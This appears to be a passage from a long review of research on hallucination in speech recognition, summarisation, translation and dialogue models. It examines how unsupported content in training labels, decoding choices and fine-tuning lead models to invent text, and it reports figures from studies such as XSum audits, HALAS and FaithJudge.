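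Whisper's encoder turns sound into internal values, and its decoder uses these and the text it has already written to produce the next piece of text. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared the decoder's internal values on speechless clips that got text and on speechless clips that correctly got none. In one late layer, four directions captured much of the difference. They found these directions using only ESC-50. Removing them reduced the share of speechless clips that got text from 44.25% to 1.50% on ESC-50 and from 76.08% to 0.87% on UrbanSound8K.

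The change also made Whisper reject 10.5% of clear audiobook recordings as containing no speech, and the word error rate on these recordings rose from 4.06% to 12.95%. The four directions therefore seem to affect whether Whisper produces any text, not just whether it invents text. Applying the change only when Whisper already gave some probability to the no-speech token lowered the word error rate to 6.17% but left more invented text.

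*Calm-Whisper* also located much of the behaviour in a few of the decoder's attention heads, but Aparin and colleagues found signs of it earlier in the model, in the encoder. A simple classifier using the encoder's values predicted better than chance which speechless clips would get text, and it did best on the last layers. They then adjusted ten features in the final encoder layer. The share of speechless test clips that got text fell from 86.88% to 29.03%, while the word error rate on clear English speech rose only from 2.11% to 2.38%. On one Chinese test, however, the share of wrong characters rose from 9.29% to 42.87%, partly because the tool that isolated the features had not been trained on Chinese speech.

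The problem therefore starts before the decoder produces any text, but this doesn't explain what caused it. Aparin and colleagues blame training segments that pair silence or music with arbitrary text. That would explain why Whisper is poor at detecting when to output nothing, but so would having too few training segments without speech. Neither study trained a model on better labels to test these explanations.

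Clips without speech are also an easy case. For *HALAS*, a dataset of difficult recordings from company earnings calls, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) paid annotators to mark words that matched no sound in the recording. A classifier that used values from three of Whisper's decoder layers caught 58.5% of the transcripts with invented words, but nearly half of the transcripts it flagged had none.

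### Would accurate labels have prevented it?

The main rival explanation is that Whisper relies on learned word patterns when the audio contains little usable information, as Zolkepli (2026) argues in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*. Decoders like Whisper's learn which words tend to follow which, and Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025) say in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* that this often makes them more accurate. Whisper learned these patterns from its labels too, so the two explanations differ on whether accurate labels would have taught it the same patterns.

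Whisper probably would have produced the peanut butter recipe even with accurate labels, because perfect transcripts of cooking videos would still teach it that a mixing bowl often comes up after bread and butter. Accurate labels could not have taught it the Amara credit. "Thanks for watching" is in between. Accurate transcripts would contain the phrase but would be empty over the closing music, so log loss would push Whisper towards writing nothing there. With enough speechless examples, what it learned about language should affect its output only for sounds unlike any in its training data.

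Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, came closest to testing this. They trained the same kind of recogniser on 360 hours of audiobooks, first with the correct labels and then with thousands of deliberately mismatched examples mixed in. In one version, each extra recording had its own unrelated sentence as a label. In another, the recordings were all different but the unrelated sentences repeated.

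With correct labels, the word error rate on clear speech was 7.27%. Wrong labels raised it to 8.47% when each wrong sentence appeared only once, and to 16.78% when the sentences were repeated. The model trained on repeated sentences often wrote them out in place of what the speaker had said. So bad labels can teach a recogniser stock phrases even when the audio is clear, and they do much more harm when they share a pattern. However, word error rate doesn't count invented sentences, and these mismatches were much cruder than a stray subtitle credit.

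The models trained on mismatched labels hallucinated even more when Frieske and Shi added noise to the recordings. This suggests that mismatched labels can make a model prone to invent text, and that poor audio can then trigger that tendency.

A recogniser's output can drift from the audio even without a decoder that has strong language habits. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied two recognisers, one of which used CTC, a method that predicts the text for each moment from the audio without looking at the text it has already produced. It therefore doesn't learn a language model in the way Whisper's decoder does. When the researchers skipped the last block of the encoder, both recognisers went wrong on nearly every utterance. But this damage was deliberate, and they present it as a precondition for hallucination, not a full account of how hallucination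 arises naturally.

### Newer recognisers

Other speech recognisers also invent words. For HALAS, Barański and colleagues started with 57,390 segments and picked the recordings on which seven recognisers disagreed most. Four of the seven were versions of Whisper and three came from Nvidia. All seven invented words, in between 21.4% and 43.8% of the selected recordings. These rates are far higher than would be expected for ordinary speech, but they can still be used to compare the models. The three Nvidia models ranged from 30.4% to 33.7%, while Whisper large-v3 was at 23.8%.

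Every model's invented text included the same thirteen words and phrases, among them "thank you", "okay", "question" and "ahead". These are common on earnings calls, so even accurate transcripts would contain many of them. They seem more likely to reflect common speech patterns than bad captions.

More recent systems also transcribe noise as words. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech rather than of OpenAI's model, Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of recordings that contained only noise, and Funasr-ASR did so for 29.3%. The researchers' own system, designed to detect when the signal is uncertain, did so for 4.5%.

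General-purpose models that accept audio can make the same mistake. *HalluAudio* (2026) pairs a clip of white noise with a question about what the speaker says. Of 11 models released in 2025 or earlier, six invented speech. MiMo-Audio answered "Thank you for watching!", Phi-4-Multimodal reported a request to subscribe for more videos, and GPT-4o produced a sentence about tuition costs. The question wrongly implies that someone is speaking, which may have encouraged these answers.

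Shared phrases don't prove that these models learned from the same captions, or show that every recogniser produces the phrases independently. Some newer recognisers, including later versions of Nvidia's Canary and Parakeet, were trained partly on transcripts generated by Whisper, so text that Whisper made up could have become their training labels wherever the filters missed it.

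## Summaries that contain facts missing from the article

Unsupported content is easier to study in summaries than in transcripts, because anyone can compare the article with the label and mark what the label adds. Much of this work has used XSum, a dataset of BBC articles. In the best-known study, about three quarters of XSum's labels contained something the article did not support, as did about three quarters of the summaries written by models trained on them.

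### What XSum removes from the article

Narayan and colleagues designed XSum to discourage copying. In earlier news datasets, a program could score well by repeating the first few sentences of the article. XSum's labels average 23 words, and its articles average 431. In the labels, 36% of the words don't appear in the article, compared with 17% for summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail and 23% for the New York Times. The developers took this as a sign that XSum requires rewording. Some of it does, but counting new words doesn't distinguish paraphrases from added facts.

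Each label is the article's opening sentence, so removing that sentence from the article may remove the only mention of a fact. Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, discuss this problem in XL-Sum, a larger collection of BBC articles and summaries. For example, a summary may give a person's full name while the rest of the article uses only the surname. They add that the journalist wants to catch the reader's interest, and that a short article would be tedious if it repeated its opening.

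In such pairs, the label often gives a full name where the article gives only a surname. Log loss then rewards the model for supplying a first name, whether or not it can predict the right one. This may be why one system wrote "Nigel Goldsmith", although that article did mention "Zac" further down.

### Counting the additions

Maynez and colleagues picked 500 articles at random from XSum's test set. For each, they took the BBC's sentence and a summary from each of four systems trained on XSum. PtGen and TConvS2S used older designs, and PtGen could copy words from the article. TranS2S and BertS2S were both Transformers, the design behind today's language models. TranS2S started from random values, while BertS2S started from BERT, a model already trained on a large amount of text.

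Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries and marked the words that the article did not support. The table gives the percentage of summaries in which all three marked at least one word in common. For the last column, annotators also checked the systems' unfaithful summaries against sources such as Wikipedia.

| Source of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Faithful, or unfaithful but true |
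|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 27.3% |
| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 26.9% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 25.3% |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 34.7% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | Not checked |

On average, an annotator marked about 1.2 extrinsic passages per BBC sentence. These passages averaged seven words, roughly a third of a typical label.

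Other audits of BBC summaries found fewer additions. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues had crowdworkers judge 100 XSum labels, and the average rating implies that about 63% were unfaithful. Gilhuly and Shahzad cite a manual review of English summaries in XL-Sum that put the figure at 37%. The exact share is uncertain because the samples differ and the readers probably differed in how much they were willing to infer, but even the lowest figure is more than a third.

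Maynez and colleagues report that over 90% of the systems' extrinsic additions were wrong, which slightly overstates what they measured. Annotators judged each summary as a whole, so a summary with a true year and a false name counted as false. So did a summary with an addition that nobody could confirm, and all three annotators had to agree before a summary counted as true. By this test, about 3% of PtGen's summaries with extrinsic additions were true, and about 10% of BertS2S's. The researchers didn't check the BBC sentences because they presumed that the journalists had their facts right, which seems reasonable.

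Even so, the BBC would have to have made a great many errors to close a gap this large. As one would expect from log loss, the systems learned to add details about as often as the journalists did, without learning what the journalists knew.

The study can't show that the labels caused the additions, because all four systems trained on the same labels and none trained on faithful summaries for comparison. The similar totals could be partly a coincidence, and some of the differences in the table must come from the models. The systems misrepresented material from the article more than twice as often as the journalists did. BertS2S had the same labels and much the same design as TranS2S, but it was faithful more often, and its extrinsic additions were true about twice as often, most likely because of what BERT had already learned.

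### Why the usual score missed the problem

Developers normally compared summarisers by ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with the reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. None of these scores depends on the article, so if the reference contains an unsupported fact, repeating it raises a summary's score.

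A summary can score higher on ROUGE-1 by getting a fact wrong than by leaving it out. ROUGE-1 is usually twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both texts. Suppose a 20-word medical summary shares ten words with the first 20 words of its reference, which then ends with "The evidence is current to June 2015". If the summary gives no date, it scores 20/47, or 0.43. If it adds "The evidence is current to March 2016", which has the wrong date, it gains five matching words and scores 30/54, or 0.56.

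Given an article about Zac Goldsmith's Conservative nomination, PtGen wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor. The summary scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, well above PtGen's average of 30.0.

Maynez and colleagues compared several automatic scores with their annotators' judgments. The three versions of ROUGE had correlations with faithfulness of between 0.16 and 0.20, where 1 would be perfect agreement. BERTScore, which also gives credit for words with similar meanings, did no better, at 0.19. An entailment classifier, a model that estimates whether one text follows from another, had the highest correlation, at 0.43, even though it was trained on pairs of single sentences and had to judge whole articles.

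They also used the classifier to pick one of the four systems' summaries for each article. This raised the share of faithful summaries to 31.5%, from 26.9% for BertS2S alone, but ROUGE-1 fell from 38.4 to 35.9. A developer who went by ROUGE would have rejected the improvement. (Entailment has its own weakness as a score, since a summariser can get full marks by copying the article's first sentence.)

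The researchers excluded a fifth system from the human evaluation because it scored poorly on automatic metrics such as ROUGE, so the study doesn't show how often that system's additions were true. This was the system that correctly supplied "2016" for the Goldsmith article.

Word overlap is a crude measure, but unfaithful references caused much of the mismatch between overlap scores and faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues ranked a range of summarisers by ROUGE-L and by human ratings of faithfulness. On XSum, summarisers with higher ROUGE-L scores tended to be slightly less faithful (rank correlation −0.27). On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, where annotators rated the references much more faithful, the correlation was 0.54. When the researchers replaced the references for some XSum articles with new summaries by paid freelance writers, the correlation became much more positive.

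### Descriptions written from tables

Labels can also contain facts missing from the source when the source is a table of data instead of an article. In WikiBio, a dataset built from Wikipedia's fact boxes, the labels are first sentences. Ji and colleagues cite a 2019 check by Dhingra and others, which found that 62% of these sentences contain information missing from the box. RotoWire, which Wiseman and others introduced in 2017, pairs basketball game statistics with written reports. A sports reporter knows things about a game that its statistics leave out, just as a headline writer knows the day of the week and a doctor writing a hospital summary knows the patient.

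Tables make unsupported content easier to detect because they list the available facts. Dhingra and others used this to design a score called PARENT. Maynez and colleagues say that PARENT compares phrases from both the output and the reference with the table, and measures how accurate the output is on content the table supports.

### Are true additions a fault?

Maynez and colleagues accept true additions that improve a summary. They point out that a good sports report draws on the writer's understanding of the game, and that a summary for a particular audience may need background that the article omits. Gilhuly and Shahzad take the stricter view that a model summarising a text should not add outside knowledge, even if it is correct and relevant, though they regard such additions as one of the most harmless kinds of hallucination.

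The disagreement is partly about what the reader wants. Someone who reads a summary to find out what a contract says has no use for a fact from elsewhere, while someone catching up on the news might welcome it. It also matters whether the reader can trust the added fact. A BBC reader can rely on a reporter whose job is to find out. The reader of a machine summary usually can't see which details came from the article, and if only one addition in ten is true, allowing additions for the sake of the true ones will mostly let in false ones. The choice of standard therefore made little difference for the systems of 2020. Counting true additions as acceptable raised BertS2S's share of acceptable summaries only from 26.9% to 34.7%.

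True additions were still a minority in FaithBench, a test made up of summaries of 75 articles by ten more recent language models. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, explain that annotators labeled an addition "benign" if it was true but absent from the article, and "unwanted" if it was unsupported or contradicted the article. By the worst label that most annotators gave, 396 of the 750 summaries were unwanted, 84 benign, 67 questionable and 203 consistent with the article. These proportions are not typical, because FaithBench's developers chose articles on which automatic detectors disagreed. The ranking of the ten models also changed depending on which label counted against them.

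A strict standard is hard to enforce automatically. When Tamber and colleagues used their own automatic judge to sort the summaries into three groups, it classed 51 of the 84 benign summaries as consistent.

There is a stronger case for being strict about facts missing from the article when they appear in training labels than when they appear in outputs. If a label adds "2016" and the article doesn't mention it, the label mostly teaches the model to include a year, even if 2016 is correct.

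### Summarisers that follow instructions

Developers can now ask a general-purpose language model for a summary without first training it on a dataset like XSum. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 XSum articles, with three crowdworkers judging whether each summary was faithful. These are the average ratings, along with those for articles from CNN and the Daily Mail:

| Source of the summary | XSum | CNN and Daily Mail |
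|---|---|---|
| Original references | 37% | 84% |
| Pegasus, trained on the references | 57% | 97% |
| Brio, trained on the references | 58% | 94% |
| GPT-3, instruction only | 80% | 76% |
| InstructGPT, instruction only | 97% | 99% |
| InstructGPT, after five references | 77% | 98% |

InstructGPT is GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions. The extra training mattered more than size, since a 350-million-parameter version of InstructGPT was about as faithful on XSum as the ordinary 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

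Pegasus did well when it trained on the CNN and Daily Mail references and poorly when it trained on XSum's. The labels probably account for some of this gap, but the tasks also differ. XSum summaries are a single sentence, while CNN and Daily Mail summaries are several sentences, which are easier to copy from the article.

The last row is better evidence about the labels. The researchers put five XSum articles and their BBC sentences in the prompt before the article to be summarised. With the same model and test articles, faithfulness fell from 97% to 77%. Five examples from CNN and the Daily Mail made almost no difference. So a model that can summarise faithfully may stop doing so when it imitates labels that contain facts missing from their articles.

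The size of the drop may not be typical. To save space, the researchers chose example articles of only 50 to 150 tokens, or about 40 to 110 words. Gilhuly and Shahzad spot-checked XL-Sum articles of under 100 words, many of them routine police reports or photo captions, and found that their summaries very often contained extra information. The examples also taught InstructGPT to write more like the BBC, and its coherence rating rose from 4.41 to 4.83 out of 5. Some of the lost faithfulness could have come from this change in style.

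InstructGPT scored high partly because it copied. In a separate comparison with the freelance writers, 92% of the words in its summaries came from the article, and the passages it copied averaged 12 words. The writers took 81% of their words from the article, and their copied passages averaged two words. Yet crowdworkers rated 93% of the writers' summaries faithful, so people can reword an article freely without adding to it. Unlike the systems trained on XSum, these writers saw the whole BBC article, including its first sentence, and were asked only to summarise it.

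Gilhuly and Shahzad found a similar gap between models and BBC reference summaries in a much larger sample. They ran seven summarisers, four of them large language models, on 6,370 articles from XL-Sum. GPT-3.5 then split each summary into individual facts and checked them against the article. It marked 69% of the facts in the BBC summaries as supported, and between 85% and 90% of those in the machine summaries.

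The checker, GPT-3.5, made mistakes. It accepted only 88% of the facts from TextRank, one of the seven summarisers, which copies two sentences from the article and so should always pass. The small differences between the summarisers therefore mean little. The gap of at least 16 percentage points between them and the BBC summaries is harder to attribute to the checker.

### Rates in 2025 and 2026

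The lowest published hallucination rates come from a leaderboard started in 2023 by Vectara, which sells hallucination-detection software. Models summarise short passages, and an automatic detector scores the results. A copy on Ecosyste.ms from August 2025 shows the best models hallucinating in 0.6% to 1.1% of summaries.

These figures depend heavily on the detector. Tamber and colleagues, several of whom worked at Vectara, tested the detector's open version on four sets of summaries that people had annotated. Its accuracy averaged about 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. They therefore built FaithJudge, which shows a language model how people marked other summaries of the same article before asking it to judge a new one. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge reached 84% on FaithBench.

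FaithJudge gives much higher rates. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists rates for 12 models, from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B. The rate for o3-mini was 12.5%, compared with 0.8% on Vectara's board. The rates are higher partly because FaithJudge detects hallucinations better and partly because it uses harder material. Its articles come from FaithBench and from another dataset in which at least one model had hallucinated on every source. Some of its tasks are answering questions or describing a business from a data record.

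In late 2025, Vectara replaced its summarization test with a harder one that has more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and technology. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. Stronger reasoning evidently did not guarantee a more faithful summary. The instructions forbid models to infer anything or use their own knowledge, so a model that draws a sound conclusion from the article might also fail.

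Nobody has scored these models and the 2020 systems in the same way, so the rates aren't directly comparable. But the drop from more than 70% is so large that differences in scoring probably don't explain all of it. The newer models still add information that isn't in the article, even when they are given the article and told to use nothing else.

More specialised summaries have the problem too. *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries* (Nirujan, 2026) examined 80 summaries of software bug reports, which should state how to reproduce the bug, what happened and what should have happened. About 12.3% contained fabricated content, and 47.9% left out information they should have included.

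## How much comes from the labels and how much from the model

The systems trained on XSum added unsupported content about as often as the BBC journalists did. *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization* (2023) found a similar match for summaries of charts. In that study, 20 of 50 training labels contained something the chart did not support, as did 18 of 50 summaries from a model. We would expect similar rates if the models learned to embellish from the labels, but something else about the models might also have produced them.

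To separate the two causes, researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed. If the same model embellishes less after training on better labels, the labels were at least partly responsible, as happened with Whisper's speaker names. If two models learn from the same labels and one embellishes much more, the labels alone can't explain the difference. Both kinds of experiment have found large effects.

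### Correcting the labels

Dušek and colleagues trained the same text generators on original and corrected versions of their restaurant data. They did not rewrite the crowdworkers' descriptions. Instead, a script changed the records to agree with them, so if a worker had put a riverside coffee shop in the city centre, the record now gave the city centre too. The generators therefore learned to write much the same sentences as before, and the main change was that the input now supported them. (The researchers also dropped about a fifth of the training descriptions, because they overlapped with the test set.)

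The error rate is the number of added, missing and wrong facts divided by the number of facts in the records. Correcting the labels lowered it from 15.94% to 0.97% for the plain version of a generator called TGen. With a reranker, which compares several candidate descriptions with the record and picks the best match, TGen's rate fell from 4.27% to 0.12%. Adding the reranker alone therefore removed almost three quarters of the plain version's errors, while correcting the labels alone removed 94%. Another generator, SC-LSTM, only improved from 31.51% to 29.37%, so most of its errors must have had a different cause.

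But nearly all of TGen's errors were omissions. After training on the original data, the plain version left out 15.77% of the facts and added only 0.06%. With the corrected data, additions rose to 0.20%.

A smaller experiment in the same study gives more evidence about additions. The researchers corrected only the added facts in one copy of the training data and only the missing facts in another. On a corrected test set, plain TGen's additions fell from 0.34% to 0.02% after training on the first copy and rose to 0.43% after training on the second. This suggests that added facts in the labels cause added facts in the output, but the rates are tiny. The script also checks only the dataset's eight kinds of fact, so it would miss an invented remark about friendly staff.

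### Inserting faulty translations

Researchers can also make labels worse on purpose. Khayrallah and Koehn added five kinds of faulty sentence pair to good German-English training data. They trained two systems on each mixture, a neural network and an older statistical system that assembles translations from short phrases.

The most harmful pairs gave a German sentence as its own translation. When the researchers added one such pair for every five good ones, the neural system copied 60% of the test sentences word for word, while the statistical system copied at most one sentence. Copying differs from embellishment because it adds nothing to the input, but the comparison shows that the same bad labels can ruin one model and barely affect another. The copying required both the labels and the neural system, so it makes little sense to attribute a percentage of it to the labels.

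Randomly mismatched translations did much less damage. Even with as many mismatched pairs as good ones, the neural system's BLEU score fell only from 27.2 to 25.3. But BLEU measures average translation quality, so a small number of invented translations may not show up in the score.

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, looked for those directly. They added 21,000 mismatched pairs to 160,000 good ones, arranging the mismatches in four ways, and read the translations of 21 test sentences. The table gives their results for German to English.

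| Mismatched pairs in the training data | Translations of the 21 test sentences |
|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations |
| 21,000 different sentences, each with a different unrelated translation | 7 hallucinations |
| 21,000 different sentences sharing 21 unrelated translations | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them exact copies of a training label |
| The 21 test sentences, each with 1,000 unrelated translations | 16 repetitive loops |
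| The 21 test sentences, each with one unrelated translation repeated 1,000 times | All 21 exactly as in the mismatched labels |

The type of error in the labels largely determined the type of error in the output. Labels that appeared with many different inputs became stock phrases in the output, much as Frieske and Shi found in speech recognition. When one input had many conflicting labels, the model often repeated itself. For example, one translation used "has been in the past" twice in a sentence about the US and the world, though the source was about an unpleasant situation.

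The seven hallucinations in the second row are more surprising, because those mismatches had no text in common. But the test sentences came from the same kind of source as the mismatched ones, so the model may have learned that sentences of this kind get unrelated translations. All five models scored within one BLEU point of each other on ordinary test sentences, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the problem. From English to German, the pattern was similar but weaker, with three hallucinations in the second row and two in the third.

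Most labels that cause embellishment are less obviously wrong than these. In *Beyond Noise*, Briakou and Carpuat (2021) replaced individual words in French-English training pairs with more general or more specific ones. Altering 20% of the pairs lowered the BLEU score only from 30.9 to 30.5, but altering 50% lowered it to 25.0. The sharp drop may partly reflect a majority effect like the one in the date example, where the most likely output changes once more than half the labels share a fault.

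Meng, Wu and Monz (2025), in *How to Learn in a Noisy World?*, trained a model on data that included translations matching only part of the source, and another on the same data with those pairs removed. With half the data mismatched, the model scored 30.5, compared with 32.0 for the good half alone, so the mismatched pairs lowered the score. But neither of these studies counted how many details the models invented.

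### Training different models on the same conversations

The best-known comparison of models is the study of chatbots by Dziri and colleagues. They used three datasets of crowdworkers' conversations about a given text: Wizard of Wikipedia, CMU-DoG (about films) and TopicalChat. Two linguistics students judged 200 human replies from each dataset. In Wizard of Wikipedia, 19.7% of the replies had no support in the text and another 42.3% mixed supported and unsupported content, for a total of 62%. Crowdworkers who judged 4,000 replies from the same dataset put the total at 74.4%.

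The researchers then trained three models on each dataset. GPT-2 is an early OpenAI language model. DoHA has separate mechanisms for attending to the text and to the conversation so far. CTRL is GPT-2 with control tokens, extra markers in the input that steer it towards objective replies supported by the text. The same two judges read 200 replies from each model. In the table, the first figure is the share of replies with any unsupported content. The figure in brackets is the share of uncooperative replies, which the text supported but which did not fit the conversation.

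| Source of the replies | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 62.0% (8.5%) | 66.5% (4.1%) | 63.9% (0.5%) |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% (3.6%) | 81.5% (5.5%) | 79.0% (5.0%) |
| DoHA | 68.5% (7.1%) | 72.5% (5.0%) | 78.0% (5.0%) |
| CTRL | 36.0% (42.0%) | 67.0% (17.0%) | 65.2% (20.7%) |

GPT-2 added unsupported content more often than the people it learned from on all three datasets, by 15 to 19 percentage points. DoHA clearly did so only on TopicalChat, since each figure comes from only 200 replies and a gap of less than about nine points could be chance. When the crowdworkers added something of their own to a Wizard of Wikipedia reply, they usually combined it with material from the text, whereas 66% of GPT-2's replies on that dataset were entirely unsupported, more than three times the human share.

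CTRL was trained on the same conversations as GPT-2 but gave unsupported replies less than half as often on Wizard of Wikipedia, so the labels alone do not determine how much a model embellishes. However, CTRL often avoided unsupported replies by copying large chunks of the source text, regardless of what the other person had said. Only 19.5% of its replies were both supported and cooperative, compared with 11.7% for GPT-2 and 24.1% for the crowdworkers.

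The study behind these rates counts personal opinions, feelings and experiences as hallucinations. For example, if the text defines science fiction and someone replies that it is an amazing genre, the reply counts as a hallucination. Such personal remarks made up 51% of the hallucinations in the Wizard of Wikipedia labels, 56% in CMU-DoG and 62% in TopicalChat. The share of human replies with unsupported factual claims was therefore probably closer to 30% than 60%.

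GPT-2 and DoHA mostly amplified these personal remarks, so the study is weaker evidence that they invented more facts about the world. The models' remarks are still a kind of embellishment. A crowdworker who mentions a hobby presumably has one, but GPT-2, asked about cinematography, claimed to have been doing photography for over 15 years. The models couldn't see the workers' lives, which were hidden information like the search date that only the writers of the medical summaries knew.

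The study has no model trained on faithful replies, so it can't show how much of the 81.2% would have remained with better labels. (FaithDial, a corrected version of Wizard of Wikipedia, later made that comparison possible.)

Raunak and colleagues saw signs of amplification in translation too. They had models translate their own training sentences and used a rough automatic count to look for hallucinations. For a model trained without any of the added mismatches, the count was 41 in the original labels and 120 in the model's translations. For the model whose mismatched labels repeated the same 21 sentences, the count in its translations was 688. Developers often train new models on such output, which would give the new models worse labels than the first model had.

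### Why a model might exceed its labels

Dziri and colleagues suggest several possible causes of amplification, including decoding, but did not test them. Their models used nucleus sampling, which picks each word at random from the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, here 60%. They suspect that the most likely reply is often the correct one and that sampling leads the model away from it.

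The decoding setting could also increase embellishment. Suppose the first word decided whether a reply would stick to the text, and 62% of the labels started with the word that led away from it. That word would reach the 60% total by itself, so the model would choose it every time. Unsupported replies would rise from 62% to 100%, even though the model had learned the proportions perfectly. Real replies rarely depend on one word, so the effect would be weaker. Greedy decoding should reduce embellishment if the researchers are right and increase it if this majority effect is stronger. Running the same models with several decoding settings would help decide between these explanations.

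Decoding can also amplify a rare fault. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) cites a 2018 experiment by Ott and others on translations that copy the source. When 1% of the labels were copies, BLEU fell by 3.3 points with a beam of 20. As with the empty translations, a copy can be more probable than any single good translation because the probability of a good translation is split among many versions.

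Exposure bias is another suggested cause. During training, a model predicts each word from the correct words before it, but in use it continues from its own words, including any mistakes. It may therefore rely too much on what it has already written and too little on the input.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this with German-English models trained on medical text. Two native German speakers looked for translations that were at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. These made up 1% to 2% of translations of other medical text, but 33% to 35% when the source was about computing or law, or came from the Koran or film subtitles. For a line from the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth, one model wrote "Do not drive or use machines." That is presumably a correct translation of something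 in a medicine leaflet, so a model can hallucinate text it learned from accurate labels when the input is unfamiliar.

The researchers then gave the models further training with minimum risk training, which avoids exposure bias. The model writes several translations of its own, and training favours the ones closest to the reference. With the same data, hallucinations on unfamiliar text fell from 35% to 29% for one model and from 33% to 26% for another. Exposure bias therefore seems to explain some of the hallucinations, though the method also changes what training rewards, which could account for part of the improvement. The choice of decoding method mattered at least as much. Without the extra training, the second model hallucinated in 27% of cases with greedy decoding and 39% with a beam of 50.

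Wang and Sennrich also compared the probabilities a model gave to correct translations of unfamiliar text and to random sentences from the medical data. After the first few words, the probabilities were about the same, so a translation that started badly was unlikely to recover. On familiar medical text, the model gave the correct opening a much higher probability, which made a bad start much less likely.

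Dziri and colleagues tested their chatbots on conversations from the same datasets used to train them, so exposure bias may have played a smaller part in their results. But a question restricts the reply far less than a source sentence restricts its translation, and a chatbot has more chances to drift from its source text.

Earlier training could also contribute, because all three chatbots started from models already trained on large amounts of text. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) notes that language models often override the text they are given with what they learned earlier. In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026), a model fine-tuned on a specialist subject still added information from its earlier training to around 40% of its answers.

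But earlier training can also make a model more faithful, as it probably did for BertS2S on XSum. Model size matters too. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that on XSum, 70% of the summaries from Meta's one-billion-parameter Llama model were unfaithful, compared with 25% from the eight-billion-parameter model. The two models came from different releases, so size may not be the only reason for the gap.

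### Fine-tuning larger models

Fine-tuning can still teach a larger model to embellish. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial writing. They asked it to summarise 120 passages that contained no sums of money, and the share of summaries that included one rose from 0.8% before fine-tuning to 96.7% afterwards.

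Many of the invented figures recurred across summaries. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the model's summaries across the whole test, which also included passages with sums of money. One source reported that Nvidia's data centre revenue had grown by 142%, but the fine-tuned model gave growth of 13% and revenue of USD 1.3 billion.

Li and Liu used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain the invented amounts, and the original model almost never produced them. The fine-tuning must therefore have caused the change. But they do not report how many of their training labels contained unsupported amounts, so we can't tell whether the model reproduced a pattern present in nearly all of its labels or greatly amplified one present in only a few.

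Varying the share of bad labels would help to separate the labels' effect from the model's. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) did this for wrong answers in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in which 10% to 90% of the answers were correct. Another language model judged the results in finance, health and law. Performance rose sharply as the correct share went from 10% to 25%, then levelled off. The researchers describe the effect of 10% to 25% wrong answers as insignificant in one place and dramatic in another, so the study gives no clear safe limit.

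The GPT-4o results may not carry over to embellishment. Before fine-tuning, the model already got at least 96% of the test questions right in each subject, so the wrong labels conflicted with what it had learned. An unsupported detail, such as a date or a sum of money, usually doesn't contradict anything the model has learned, so even a small share of labels with such details might have more influence. Testing this would require keeping every label true and varying only how often the input supports the label.

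## Example answers that state facts the model does not know

When a question comes without a source text, the model has only its own knowledge to draw on, so a label can be true yet unsupported by what that model has learned. Researchers can therefore run the test that the GPT-4o study left open by varying how many of the true labels are already part of the model's knowledge.

### Why correct answers might teach guessing

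In a 2023 talk at Berkeley, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued that training on correct answers can teach a model to make things up. The Decoder, a technology news site, recounts two of his examples. If a model already knows that Star Wars is science fiction, training it to name the film's genre teaches it to report what it knows. But if it has never seen any mention of the spin-off about Han Solo, training it to give the title "Solo" teaches it to answer whether or not it knows. This is the same hidden-information argument that *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* made in 2021. Here, the missing z is the writer's knowledge.

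Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describes two things the model could learn from the second example. It could memorise that one title, which does no harm but doesn't help with other questions. Or it could learn to make up plausible answers, a habit that would carry over to other questions. The people who write the answers can't easily prevent this, because they don't know what the model knows. A developer who trains a small model on a larger chatbot's answers has the same problem. The small model may also learn to say "I don't know" wherever the larger one did, even when it knows the answer.

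Readers of Goldberg's post raised two good objections. Fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, so it might simply teach the model about the Han Solo film. And in OpenAI's own results for InstructGPT, supervised fine-tuning reduced hallucination compared with the original model. (It even did better than reinforcement learning, though another reader pointed out that this was true only of the largest version.)

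### Training on known and unknown facts

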